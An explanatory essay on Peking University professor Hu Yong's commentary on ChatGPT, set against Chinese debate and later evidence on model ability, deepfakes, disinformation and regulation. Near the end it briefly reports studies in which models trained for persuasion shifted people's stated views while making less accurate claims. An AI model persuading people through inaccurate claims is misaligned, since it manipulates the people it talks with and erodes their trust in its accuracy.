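# Hu Yong's Chinese-language commentary on ChatGPT and large language models

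## Who is Hu Yong, and what did he write about ChatGPT?

Hu Yong (胡泳) is a professor at Peking University's School of Journalism and Communication and one of the first people in China to write about the internet. For much of his career he has studied online speech, rumour and the power of large platforms. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write and answer questions. Hu was commenting on ChatGPT in the Chinese press by February 2023, and in 2024 he took up the subject in academic papers.

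Hu Yong joined Peking University's faculty in 2008, after nearly two decades in newspapers, magazines, television and online media, according to his university profile page, *Hu Yong*. In the second half of the 1990s he was a founding member of *Lifeweek*, a weekly news magazine, and wrote its long-running column "Being Digital". The columns became a book in 1997, *Internet: The King Who Rules*, which the university describes as the first to introduce the internet to Chinese readers. That claim may be generous, but the book was early. By Hu's own figures, only 6% of China's population had internet access six years later.

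From 2002 to 2008 Hu produced news and current affairs programmes at China Central Television. He was also editor-in-chief of *Win in China*, a reality show in which entrepreneurs competed for investment before a weekly audience of about 20 million. He translated several of the American books that shaped how Chinese readers thought about the web, including *Being Digital*, *Here Comes Everybody* and *Too Big to Know*. He is also a former columnist with a long interest in Chinese companies, and wrote a book on the appliance maker Haier.

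### His earlier work on false information

Hu had developed an account of how falsehood spreads well before ChatGPT existed. His 2009 article on rumour as a form of social protest treats rumour as a kind of rational action. He gave a fuller account in *「信息流行病」的傳播機理* (roughly "How the 'infodemic' spreads"), published in December 2020 in *Twenty-First Century*, a Chinese-language bimonthly from Hong Kong. The World Health Organization had revived the word "infodemic" at the start of the Covid pandemic. Hu defines it as an excessive mixture of true and false information that moves so fast that people struggle to find a reliable source. Some of the false information is honest error, and the rest is disinformation, which people spread on purpose.

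His explanation begins with who passes on a claim. On social media, people hear it from a friend or a parent, then again from someone else. Repetition alone makes a statement feel truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Fear adds to this. Hu borrows the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's idea of "cognitive closure", the desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. Everyone wants closure more than usual in an epidemic, and a rumour provides it sooner than science can. Hu cites a 2018 study of how fast this happens by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, who followed about 126,000 disputed English-language stories on Twitter. On average, a false story reached 1,500 people six times as fast as a true one.

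Machines already played a part in this, since automated accounts were cheap to rent and could make a fringe opinion look popular. Yet Hu held that the audience mattered most, because no number of bots could spread a lie that did not play on some human bias. In 2020, machines mostly distributed and ranked messages that people had written. Hu cites a Reuters Institute study which found that most Covid misinformation reworked existing, often true, material, and that relatively little was entirely made up. ChatGPT challenged the part of his account in which people wrote the messages, because a program could now write them too.

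Hu also warns that those in power can use widespread falsehoods as an excuse to control what people read, for instance by handing the policing to private platforms or presenting censorship as a campaign against a less controversial target. He names no country in that passage. He recommends that citizens check facts and think critically before they believe, and that society give experts more room for independent judgement. But a few pages earlier he describes ordinary people as very bad reasoners, ruled by feeling and by what they already believe, and it is hard to see why the same people would be a dependable defence against falsehoods.

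### How ChatGPT produces a sentence

In training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. In use, the model uses the text so far to give each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The World Economic Forum's video *Here's Why You Can't Tell If ChatGPT Is Telling The Truth* compares this to a very complex autocorrect and warns that a statistically likely sentence is not the same as a verifiable truth.

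A Chinese case from the time illustrates the difference. On 16 February 2023, a screenshot of a fake government notice circulated among Hangzhou residents, announcing that the city would stop restricting private cars by licence plate from 1 March. Irene Zhang (2023) reported in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, a piece for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that ChatGPT had written the notice and that it fooled people because its official style was perfect.

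Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Take the words "From 1 March the city will". Suppose a model gives "end" a probability of 0.50, "adjust" 0.35 and "keep" 0.15, and suppose that after any of these verbs the phrase "the licence-plate restrictions" follows with probability 0.6. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its steps:

- "end the licence-plate restrictions": 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30
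- "keep the licence-plate restrictions": 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09

If the city has changed nothing, the false sentence is still more than three times as likely as the true one. Cities publish notices when a rule changes but seldom announce that it hasn't, so the training text contains far more notices of change. The probabilities reflect how such notices are usually worded, regardless of what Hangzhou decided.

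Whoever made the Hangzhou notice presumably asked ChatGPT to write it. But when people ask sincere questions, the same mechanism can produce fluent statements that are false or have no source. These are usually called hallucinations.

### China in early 2023

Many of the Chinese readers who followed the argument about ChatGPT could not easily try it. That February, Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* explained that OpenAI did not offer the service in mainland China, but that people could get around the restriction. They commonly used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Hong Kong either, but students there could use VPNs freely, and on 17 February the University of Hong Kong temporarily banned ChatGPT for academic work. Irene Zhang found no such policy yet at any mainland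 university, probably because mainland students had more trouble accessing ChatGPT. Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Alibaba not to provide access to ChatGPT, and Pekingnology repeated the report without confirming it.

Chinese companies saw an opportunity. Baidu, which runs the country's dominant search engine, had made the most public progress. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors in late February that the company would open a chatbot called Ernie Bot to the public in March and build it into its search engine. Alibaba was testing a rival internally, and a co-founder of the food delivery company Meituan came out of retirement, promising to build a Chinese OpenAI. Beijing's city government promised to support companies building models comparable to ChatGPT and opened 15,880 public-sector datasets for training.

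Others were doubtful, including Xiao Fang, a reporter at the business outlet Jiemian, who argued in a widely read article that Chinese models would suffer from poor training text. Xiao quoted a Peking University professor's figures for the world's ten million top-ranked websites, where English made up 60.4% of the content and Chinese 1.4%. Xiao blamed companies such as Baidu and ByteDance for filling the Chinese web with content that passed the time and made money.

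Some of the academic commentary rested on thin evidence. Zhou Ting and Pu Cheng of the Communication University of China warned in a journal article that other countries could turn ChatGPT into a weapon of "cognitive warfare". One of their examples was a claim from the Chinese internet that ChatGPT had approved of America shooting down a stray Chinese civilian balloon but disapproved of China doing the same to an American one. Pekingnology's editor asked ChatGPT the questions and could not get those answers.

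Zhang Hongzhong (2025) recalls in *大模型发展背景下的信息传播结构变迁与传播学科思考*, an article on large models and the study of communication, that pioneers in China's media industry and universities noticed the technology's potential at the start of 2023, when the public still knew little about it. Hu belongs to that early group.

### The writings in order

In February 2023, Hu's remarks on ChatGPT appeared on Sina, a major Chinese news portal, and Pekingnology translated them into English the same month. Hu says that AI used to interpret language and images but now generates them, so it can become an "automated creator". Chinese writers call the output AIGC, for AI-generated content. Hu grants that the new tools produce more text in less time than a person can. But he says people still do the hard work of building a coherent narrative and checking its accuracy, and nobody knows when AI will catch up with them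 there. He advises people to ask how the tools can strengthen human writing and to give up the idea of replacing the writer.

Hu's tone changes when he turns to Baidu. He credits the company with "comprehensive advantages" in the relevant technologies, in China and even worldwide, and tells readers not to keep belittling Chinese technology companies. This is an understandable reply to the sort of pessimism that Xiao Fang had voiced, but it has little support as a technical judgement. The public could not yet use Ernie Bot, and the translated remarks include no test or comparison. Hu's comments on writing draw on decades of experience, but his praise of Baidu reads more like part of a shared enthusiasm. Yu Guoming of Beijing Normal University also credited Baidu with comprehensive advantages on a global scale, and two other senior academics in the same collection spoke well of the company's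 chances.

Hu's essay *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* (2023), or "Transhumans, posthumans and the possible alienation of humanity", appeared that June in *Twenty-First Century*, which had earlier published his infodemic article. Most of it concerns two ways of leaving the world behind: the billionaires' space race and the metaverse, a virtual world that Facebook's founder was promoting as the successor to the mobile internet. Hu connects them with two schools of thought. Transhumanists want to enlarge human powers through technology, while posthumanists give up the idea that human beings hold a special place.

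Hu discusses AI only in the last third. He takes his main point there from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who argued that whether people should use a new power over human life is a political question of the first order, which science cannot settle and which professional scientists and politicians should not answer on everyone's behalf. Hu adds that it is also an ethical question. He writes that no one should sell or develop a thing merely because they can. He calls those who would welcome machines as humanity's replacement "extinctionists", and traces their outlook to Descartes's separation of mind from body.

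The essay never mentions ChatGPT, which is odd for a discussion of AI from mid-2023. The pages on space are current enough to include a rocket test from 20 April that year, but the AI section relies on a newspaper article that Stephen Hawking co-wrote in 2014 and a 2018 Pew Research Center report of expert opinion. This is probably because the essay's main ideas, as Hu says in a note, come from three of his own books.

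Three of Hu Yong's books came out in 2023. Peking University gives their English titles as *Media: Return and Innovation*, *Post-Truth after Posthumanism* and *The Misguided Paths of the Global Open Internet*. The university also dates *Seismic Digital Shift* to 2023, though elsewhere on the same page it gives the date as 2020/2023. That book studies how AI, big data and connected devices are merging the traditional and digital economies.

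Hu continued this work in two academic papers in 2024. He wrote the first with Liu Chunyi, also of Peking University, and it discusses ChatGPT by name. *人机逆转、叙事僵死与无事实时代* (Liu and Hu, 2024) runs to fifteen pages in that year's first issue of the journal *探索与争鸣*. According to its abstract, the paper covers the new supply of content and the new relations between people and machines that generative AI has brought, then its drawbacks, including formulaic writing and a public without shared facts. The worry about shared facts follows on from the 2020 infodemic article, but the machine now makes the forgery as well as spreading it.

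Hu wrote the second paper alone, for the third issue of *新闻大学*. In the abstract of *如何在人工智能中看到自己* ("Seeing Oneself in Artificial Intelligence"; Hu, 2024), he objects to letting computation replace judgement in human affairs. This is a more theoretical version of what he had told Sina's readers a year earlier, that someone still has to decide whether the text is right.

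## What did Hu Yong think language models can and cannot do, and was the excitement justified?

In February 2023 Hu told Sina's readers that language models were fast but that people still had to ensure coherence and accuracy. His June essay on transhumans and posthumans relayed much larger expectations from the 2018 Pew report, which said computers might match or exceed human intelligence at complex decisions, reasoning, learning, pattern recognition and translation. Hu doesn't dispute these expectations, but he stresses that most of the report's experts, hopeful or not, worried about the technology's long-term effect on the essential parts of being human.

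Hu himself predicts that society will enter an age of robots in the second half of the century. The journal's editors made the essay sound gloomier than it is. In their afterword to the issue, they attribute to Hu the claim that posthumanism and transhumanism will inevitably end in alienation. But in his title, Hu calls the alienation only possible, and he spends the last pages on how people might become more human.

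So Hu thought the technology might go far, but he distrusted the excitement that surrounds new technology. In the same essay he explains that excitement, using the metaverse as his example. He argues that the word thrilled investors and journalists because it sounded more futuristic than "internet", and that a company whose product looks fresh and cool can stay ahead of regulators for a few years. A new virtual world also let technology companies escape the bad reputation of social media. Yet Hu grants that the space billionaires made real advances in a short time, and that a project can be unreasonable and still turn out well. On this view, hype can help us see who stands to gain from a technology, but it doesn't tell us much about whether the technology works.

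He didn't apply the theory to chatbots, though it would have fit Baidu, which he praised in February 2023, before the public could try its chatbot. By July 2026 he was known for his caution about AI. That month the *Beijing News* book review (新京报书评周刊) published a video interview with him titled *北大教授胡泳：为何从拥抱互联网到警惕 AI？* (2026), roughly "Why did Hu Yong go from embracing the internet to being wary of AI?"

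### Computation and judgement

Hu is cautious in his 2024 paper on computation and judgement. He begins with anthropomorphism, which means describing or treating a machine as if it had a human mind. He argues that this habit has influenced AI since Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. The habit rests on an assumption that brains and computers are alike.

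According to the abstract, people who accept the likeness go on to confuse predictive analytics, which estimates from data what will happen, with human decision-making. They also treat a huge data set as equal to human knowledge, social experience and cultural commitments. Calculation then starts to replace judgement in human affairs.

Suppose a university has a program that estimates each applicant's chance of finishing a degree, and it gives one applicant 90% and another 70%. The university still has to decide whether to admit the applicants most likely to graduate or those a degree would help most. Records of past students can't settle that, because the answer depends on what the university is for. If the admissions office just works down the list from the top, it has chosen the likeliest graduates without noticing that it made a choice.

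Hu's remedy is to describe intelligence as having many forms, including non-human ones, and never to think of AI in purely computational terms. He calls AI a complex "socio-technical artefact", meaning that many social processes have built it. The *Beijing News* headlined its 2026 interview with a similar idea, that human nature and technology are shaping each other.

The contrast between judgement and calculation is old. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, he argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them.

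The weakest step in Hu's argument is the claim that seeing computers as minds leads institutions to replace judgement with calculation. Institutions have often made that change without thinking of the calculator as a mind. Chinese universities admit most of their students by their score in the national entrance exam, and lenders have used credit scores for decades. They do so because scores are inexpensive to use, consistent, and hard for a well-connected family to influence. An exam score appeals to people because it is unlike a human official. Anthropomorphism better explains why someone trusts a chatbot that writes "I think" than why an admissions office ranks its applicants.

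The remedy is also in tension with the June essay. Hu worried there about posthumanists, who see no meaningful difference between people and intelligent machines, but here he wants an idea of intelligence that isn't modeled on the human kind. He can hold both positions if he means that a machine may be intelligent in its own way without gaining a person's standing to decide.

### What ChatGPT could not do in 2023

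Hu mixes the claim that prediction from data falls short of human knowledge and judgment with the claim that people should keep certain decisions for themselves. Evidence about what the models can do can refute the first claim, but better performance alone doesn't refute the second. Several Chinese scholars gathered evidence on ChatGPT's abilities in 2023, and most of their findings were unflattering.

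Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, was the most dismissive. In *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (2023), he described ChatGPT as a chatbot, an old kind of program, combined with deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large data sets. He saw no real scientific novelty in it. He attributed its partial success to sheer investment in text prepared by people, and expected the approach to stop improving because it was not based on any insight into how human intelligence is built.

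Xu compares the training to a foreigner learning kung fu at the Shaolin temple from a master who shares no language with him. The pupil guesses at a move, the master smiles or shouts, and the pupil guesses again. The comparison is good, but it leaves out the most important part, which is that the standard training method calculates how much each connection in the network contributed to an error and in which direction to change it.

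Xu concludes that such a system must repeat majority opinion because it works by guessing. He writes that if ChatGPT had existed in Ptolemy's day, Copernicus's theory would probably have counted as a wrong answer for ever. OpenAI also relied on people to rate and label text, and *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for it. Xu reasons that badly paid raters in a hurry will fall back on conventional views. This argument fits Hu's description of AI as something society builds. It is plausible, but Xu doesn't measure the effect.

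On 17 February 2023, Xu tested ChatGPT by asking it to write the last exchange between Brutus and Caesar in the manner of Shakespeare. He judged the dialogue by whether it could show a man deceiving himself, an idea he took from Jean-Paul Sartre. In the first attempt, Brutus pleaded that irresistible forces drove him and hoped that Caesar's soul would find peace in heaven, an odd wish for a Roman who lived before Christianity. When asked separately why Brutus killed Caesar, ChatGPT gave the textbook answer, so it could give the history but hadn't used it in the dialogue.

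When Xu told ChatGPT to use the history, the writing improved markedly, though he still found it full of stock phrases. He then supplied a second motive, that both men loved the same woman. ChatGPT's Brutus announced this love, and Caesar had to point out the contradiction, whereas a self-deceiving Brutus would have hidden it behind politics. Xu wrote his own version and judged it clearly better, which it may well be, but he was judging his own work. He also predicted that later versions of ChatGPT would fail too. A single session is weak evidence for that, and the improvement after one hint should have made him more careful about predicting it.

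In a second 2023 article, *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT*, Xu traced hallucinations to ChatGPT's design. He argued that human knowledge rests on a two-valued logic that separates knowing from not knowing, and that ChatGPT can only imitate this statistically. Yet he conceded that ChatGPT, which he had called a mere combination of old techniques, can greatly speed up research and can even lay out a research plan if an expert prompts it well.

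A more organised test followed in July. In *華人傳播學者對話ChatGPT* (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), twelve Chinese communication scholars each asked ChatGPT questions about the future of their field, work across disciplines and the use of AI in research. They interviewed the GPT-3.5 version in the middle of the month, and the same interview was run twice more in late July to get fuller material. The journal that published the dialogue asked two professors for a critical analysis. One was Xiao Xiaosui (2023), whose article *人機之交淡若水* compares the content and structure of meaning in all three sets of answers.

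Xiao found that GPT-3.5 could not yet hold a deep academic dialogue. It understood and answered questions only shallowly, and the pattern of its replies suggested built-in biases and limits. Xiao advised scholars not to rely on it entirely and to keep a certain distance when working with AI, citing the old saying that the friendship of gentlemen is as plain as water. Asking three times guards against one unlucky run, but the study covers only one model in one month and can't show how a different model would have answered. OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4 that March.

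Other Chinese writers were far more excited. Fang Xingdong and Zhong Xiangming, who study the internet and communication, saw the start of a revolution. Zhu Jiaming (2023), in *人工智能大模型*, called OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 a milestone in the history of human technology. Zhu's article appeared in the same issue of *Twenty-First Century* as Hu's essay. Hu's view falls between theirs and Xu's. He agreed that something had changed when machines began to generate language as well as interpret it, and he didn't share Xu's confidence that the method could go no further. But he never treated the change as a reason to hand decisions over to machines.

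### The same limits by 2025

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. That was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limit.

This is hard to reconcile with Xu's Copernicus example. The olympiad sets new problems every year, so the models can't have picked up the answers by counting opinions. Mathematics has an advantage, since a proof holds or fails regardless of how many people believe it. Politics and literature have no comparable test, so Xu's worry about conventional opinion remains stronger there.

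The other piece of evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the time horizon of the best model of the time at about an hour, on tasks that were largely software work. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of a few seconds. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months over those six years.

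Several of the limits of 2023 are now gone. Xu expected the method to stall, and it didn't. He thought a deep-learning system could never connect distant sentences in *War and Peace*, or list the characters in a new novel by itself, because it was trained on short pieces of text. Since 2024, some models have been able to take in a book of that length all at once and list its characters. He also noticed that ChatGPT had no information about the war in Ukraine, but chatbots now look up the news. Xiao's view that the models' understanding is shallow doesn't fit models that can solve new olympiad problems.

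The limit Hu described in February no longer fully holds. He had left it to people to keep a long piece of work coherent, but by early 2025 models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. He had also left the checking to people, and he still has a point there. A one-hour time horizon means that the model fails half the tasks of that length, so someone or something has to catch the failures. Neither result shows whether a model can write the Brutus that Xu wanted.

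The excited writers of 2023 had little evidence at the time, but they were closer to the truth than the doubters about what language models could do.

### What better performance leaves open

The claim about authority still holds despite all this, though it is somewhat weaker. Even if the university's program improved until its estimates were almost always right, it couldn't settle whom the university ought to serve. But many people want a human in charge simply because machines make mistakes, and that reason weakens as the machines improve. It was never very strong, because people make mistakes too. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about patients with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly every study. Hu himself, in his 2020 article on the infodemic, had a low opinion of how ordinary people reason.

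So he needs a reason that doesn't depend on people being more accurate. His June essay gives two. The first is Arendt's argument that the use of a new power is a political question. The second comes from his reading of the Brazilian philosopher Roberto Unger, who separates the godlike qualities people can have more of, such as the power to surprise and to go beyond old limits, from eternity, omniscience and completeness, which they can't have and shouldn't imitate. Hu thinks that what is best in people comes from lacking these last three. People can gain wisdom and avoid arrogance because they don't know everything, and they need one another because they are incomplete.

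Together with the 2024 paper, this suggests that judgement belongs to those who have to live with the result. When a program estimates whether a patient will survive an operation, the patient, not the program, bears the risk. But many human decision-makers also risk very little. A loan officer who turns down a stranger because of a score is barely affected by the decision. Naming a person as responsible for the decision won't achieve what Hu wants unless that person also has to give reasons and the stranger can appeal.

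## What did Hu Yong expect language models to do to Chinese readers and institutions?

Hu's remarks on Sina in February 2023 were mainly about writers. Most of his predictions for readers, schools, newsrooms and public debate come in later work. In January 2024 he published two papers, one with Liu Chunyi on the crises that generative AI brings and the other on disinformation. In an October article for *China Youth Daily*, the Communist Youth League's newspaper, Hu (2025) turned to what people need to learn.

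### Machines that write as well as sort

Before generative AI, social platforms depended on user-generated content (UGC), the posts, photos and videos that ordinary people put online. In the abstract of their paper, Liu and Hu argue that the move from UGC to AI-generated content (AIGC) has created a new content ecosystem and a new relation between people and machines. Their title calls this a "reversal", which the abstract doesn't define. They probably mean that people and machines have switched roles. People used to write the posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, while algorithms decided who saw them. Now a chatbot can write a post, and a person decides whether to publish it.

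If that is what they mean, "reversal" understates the change. Machines can now write the content, and the platforms' algorithms still decide who sees it. People are left to make the request and approve the result, and they can easily skip the approval.

Liu and Hu also take ChatGPT's bias as evidence that technology isn't neutral. Their Chinese word, 倾向性, is milder than "bias" and closer to "leaning". Their claim is easy to support, because OpenAI chose the training text, paid people to rate answers and decided which requests the model should refuse, and each choice favours some answers over others. Finding out which way a model leans, and how far, is harder because it requires testing. The story about ChatGPT and the two balloons, which Pekingnology's editor could not reproduce, shows how readily people judge a model's bias without testing it.

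The same argument applies to Chinese models, although the abstract names only ChatGPT. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". So a reader who switches from ChatGPT to Baidu's Ernie Bot replaces one leaning with another. Comparing Ernie Bot with other Chinese chatbots won't reveal the part of that leaning they share, since the rule covers all of them.

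### The digital eight-legged essay

Liu and Hu call machine writing a "digital eight-legged essay" (数字八股), which Chinese readers will recognize as an old complaint about institutions as well as style. From the fifteenth century until the early twentieth, candidates for government office in China had to write essays in a fixed sequence of parts, including four pairs of matching passages, the eight "legs". In 1942 Mao Zedong attacked Communist Party writers for an eight-legged style full of stock phrases.

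They explain that AI needs an enormous database of stories to generate text, and that the convenience hides a danger of narratives going stiff and dead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an essay involves five choices, such as how to open and which example to use, and 60% of human writers take the conventional option at each one. If the choices are independent, about 8% of writers (0.6⁵), or three students in a class of forty, will be conventional throughout. A program that always took the most likely option would write the fully conventional essay all forty times. Real chatbots add some randomness, so their essays vary more than this, but they still tend toward the conventional options. Once the essays are online, later models may learn from them too.

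Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested something close to this in a 2024 experiment. They had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, especially when the writer was not very creative, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

The Chinese evidence comes from universities. Huang Jun, who teaches at South-Central Minzu University and wrote for the same newspaper page as Hu in October 2025, cites a 2024 survey of more than 3,000 students at 13 universities. About 86% of the undergraduates used generative AI for their studies at least sometimes, and three or four in ten said they copied its output directly. The true share is probably higher, since students have a reason not to admit to copying. Huang also complains of postgraduates who generate whole papers full of grand, empty, circular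 phrases and AI-invented facts. Liu and Hu had predicted something very close to this. Huang now gives quizzes without phones and asks for reading notes with page numbers, which a teacher can check in case a chatbot made them up.

Yet the imperial essay was formulaic because examiners rewarded the formula. A university that passes empty papers written by a chatbot was probably passing empty papers before, and the same goes for an office that wants a monthly report nobody reads. Such writing now takes almost no effort with AI. A good part of the danger lies in what teachers and managers will accept, though Liu and Hu attribute it to the technology in their abstract.

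### The age of no facts

Liu and Hu's last worry is deepfakes, AI-made images, sound or video that pass for recordings of real people or events. They argue that deepfakes lead to a condition "without facts", hence the phrase "age of no facts" (无事实时代) at the end of the paper's title. The English version of the abstract omits this point.

In *公共安全视角下深度伪造风险的概念模型与生成机理*, a paper on deepfakes and public safety, Zhan Guobin and Chen Yifan (2025) explain why deepfakes are harmful. People have always relied on their eyes and ears, and Chinese internet users have a saying for this, 有图有真相, roughly "if there's a picture, it's true". At first, this habit leads people to believe deepfakes. Once they know how easy forgery is, they may start to doubt real pictures too, and anyone caught on camera can call the recording a fake. Only this general doubt justifies a term as strong as Liu and Hu's.

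In the autumn of 2025, an image of the bronze statue of the monk Xuanzang in Xi'an covered in moss spread on the Chinese internet. Lu Jiayin, a journalism professor at Renmin University, reports that it caused a heated discussion until the local temple explained that it was AI-made. The phrase "age of no facts" is too strong for cases like this, where someone could ask the temple and learn the truth. It fits better where the only people who can confirm a claim have an interest in denying it, as when a video seems to show a factory dumping waste.

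The worry has since appeared in official media. In September 2026 Xin Yanyan and Wang Yibo of Fudan University wrote for a research institute of the state news agency Xinhua about regulating deepfakes. They called deepfakes a major risk to public perceptions and individual rights, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026).

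### Four ways to spread a falsehood

Hu is the sole author of *人工智能驱动的虚假信息* ("AI-driven disinformation"), published in the journal *南京社会科学* in 2024. According to the abstract, AI increases the amount, speed, variety and virality of disinformation, and automates both the writing and the campaigns. Hu names four methods: deepfakes and language models, which produce the material; social bots, which are software-run accounts that pose as people and spread it; and microtargeting, which uses personal data to choose a message for each person. Hu expects the result to damage trust in verifiable facts and democratic governance, until citizens doubt that truth is possible in public life.

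Platforms can easily block identical copies of a false story, but a language model can reword it into thousands of versions that are much harder to catch. In April 2023, for example, police in Gansu province found a false story about a train that had killed nine road workers. More than twenty accounts on Baidu's publishing platform had posted it, and it had drawn about 15,000 clicks. According to the police, a man surnamed Hong had collected news stories from past years and used ChatGPT to reword them so that they would get past the platform's check for duplicates. He wanted the income from the traffic.

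Still, 15,000 clicks is very little in a country with more than a billion internet users. Three months before Hu's paper, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce, they wrote, and demand limits their effect. Hu had said much the same about bots in 2020. In the 2024 abstract, he writes mostly about supply and doesn't explain why a larger supply should now matter more than he used to think.

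Hu gives a possible answer in a later article, *当AI开始操控情绪，人类该担何责* ("When AI begins to manipulate emotions, what responsibility should humans bear?"). He writes that the most important change is the machines' ability to generate context. Older tools produced a text, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, can also supply the causes, story and mood that shape how people interpret it. The agent might then create some of the demand itself.

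Hu's example is OpenClaw, an agent that Chinese users call "the lobster". It runs on a person's own computer, reads email, sends messages and starts up at intervals to determine what needs doing. Hu describes it as a security risk because it can access private data and communicate with the outside world. The same access would give a microtargeting campaign nearly all the personal information it could use.

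### Who would carry out the remedies in China?

Hu thinks no single solution, psychological or technical, can deal with disinformation. His 2024 paper proposes combining five measures: assign accountability, use the platforms as gatekeepers, protect the normal supply of news, drown out false information with good information, and improve the public's literacy. These measures would suit almost any country, but how they would work in China depends on who carries out each one.

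The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is responsible for assigning accountability. Its 2023 measures make a company responsible for what its model generates and, as Lu points out, require lawful sources of training data. Since September 2025, labelling rules have required a visible mark on AI-made content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. Lu compares the provider to a carmaker and the user to a driver, both of whom have duties.

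These rules work best on companies that want to stay in business. They are weaker against someone like Hong, who used an American chatbot that OpenAI didn't offer in China. The Xuanzang picture spread only weeks after the labelling rules took effect. The rules also don't make officials answer for their own false statements. Hu's 2020 warning about censorship applies here, but the 2024 abstract doesn't address it.

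The gatekeepers would be companies such as Tencent, ByteDance and Weibo. They have the staff and software to do the job, and the labelling rules require them to check uploads for the hidden mark. It is less certain what their motives would be. Zhan and Chen count the platforms' algorithms among the forces that spread deepfakes. In the June 2023 issue of *Twenty-First Century*, which also carried Hu's essay on posthumans, Ma Aifang studied how a Chinese internet giant pushed news about Covid to its users. The journal's editors describe the company's approach as a clever compromise that met the regulators' demands while limiting the harm to its revenue. Satisfying regulators and protecting revenue are both different aims from keeping the news accurate.

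Chinese scholars disagree about whom to fear. Zhang Wenxiang (2025), in *生成式人工智能虚假信息的舆论生态挑战与治理进路*, warns that private power, which follows the logic of capital and technology, can take public power hostage. Zhang wants to integrate the data infrastructure and involve many parties in governing it. In 2020, Hu feared that the state would hand the policing of speech to private platforms. Both could be right, since a company that has power over its users may still be unable to refuse its regulator.

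Protecting the supply of news would be harder still. Only licensed outlets may report political news online in China, and the party or the state controls most of them, so in a crisis the supply depends on officials who may prefer silence. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a chat group about a new SARS-like illness. His warning was largely right, but days later the police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. Liu Haiming, a journalism professor at Chongqing University, wants reporters to get better at checking AI-made material, which would help with forgeries but wouldn't have helped Li.

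Drowning falsehood in good information is the weakest of the five. Hu uses "infodemic" to mean an excess of information, and true information adds to that excess. Flooding also works with material of any quality. In 2017 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly cheerful ones that changed the subject. Language models make posts like these cheaper to produce, too.

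Literacy depends less on the regulator, and it is the remedy to which Hu returned.

### From reading charts to questioning algorithms

In the 2025 article, Hu defines data literacy as the ability to read, understand, create, interpret, evaluate and communicate data. Teachers used to concentrate on charts and statistics, including how charts can mislead. Hu considers this too narrow now that algorithms recommend, generate and decide. He wants people to ask where the data comes from, whose interests the algorithm serves, and whose voices disappear in the processing.

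He then argues that skill alone may not help. Large technology companies and state bodies hold most of the data, and a citizen who understands it perfectly may still have no way to refuse. So he extends literacy to include understanding who has power over data, joining discussions of data policy and challenging unfair algorithms. He thinks schools should care less about whether students can process data in Python than about whether they understand how the processing affects people.

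Hu also argues that although tools such as ChatGPT let more people analyse data, students may learn to get a result without understanding the principle behind it. He calls this "intelligent ignorance" (智能化的愚昧). For instance, a chatbot can compare two schools' average exam results in seconds, but a student who has never worked through such a comparison may not think to ask whether one school selects its pupils.

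The article ends by calling for literacy as a way to resist being shaped by algorithms and reduced to data points. But Hu doesn't tell readers where to take their objections, and without some channel for them, a person can see exactly how an algorithm is unfair and be no better off. Hu never mentions China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which would have been a useful place to start. It lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and refuse a decision that a machine made alone.

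### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

The forecasts about disinformation depend on machine-made messages influencing people, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published three experiments on 19 language models, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with a model. The conversations shifted the views people stated afterwards. Extra training in persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These results support Hu's pairing of language models with disinformation, but they rest on what people told researchers, which may not reflect a real change of mind.

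Hu's later fear, of a machine that supplies the context, is harder to test. A chatbot might make slanted remarks about some economic policy during months of helping someone with other things, and experiments that use single conversations can't measure how much those remarks would influence that person.

In 2024 Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader brought no clear gain. So Hu was right that language models could persuade people, but the evidence is much weaker for the personal targeting that makes the prospect frightening. Neither study tested the condition Hu describes, in which people see falsehoods all day from many accounts.

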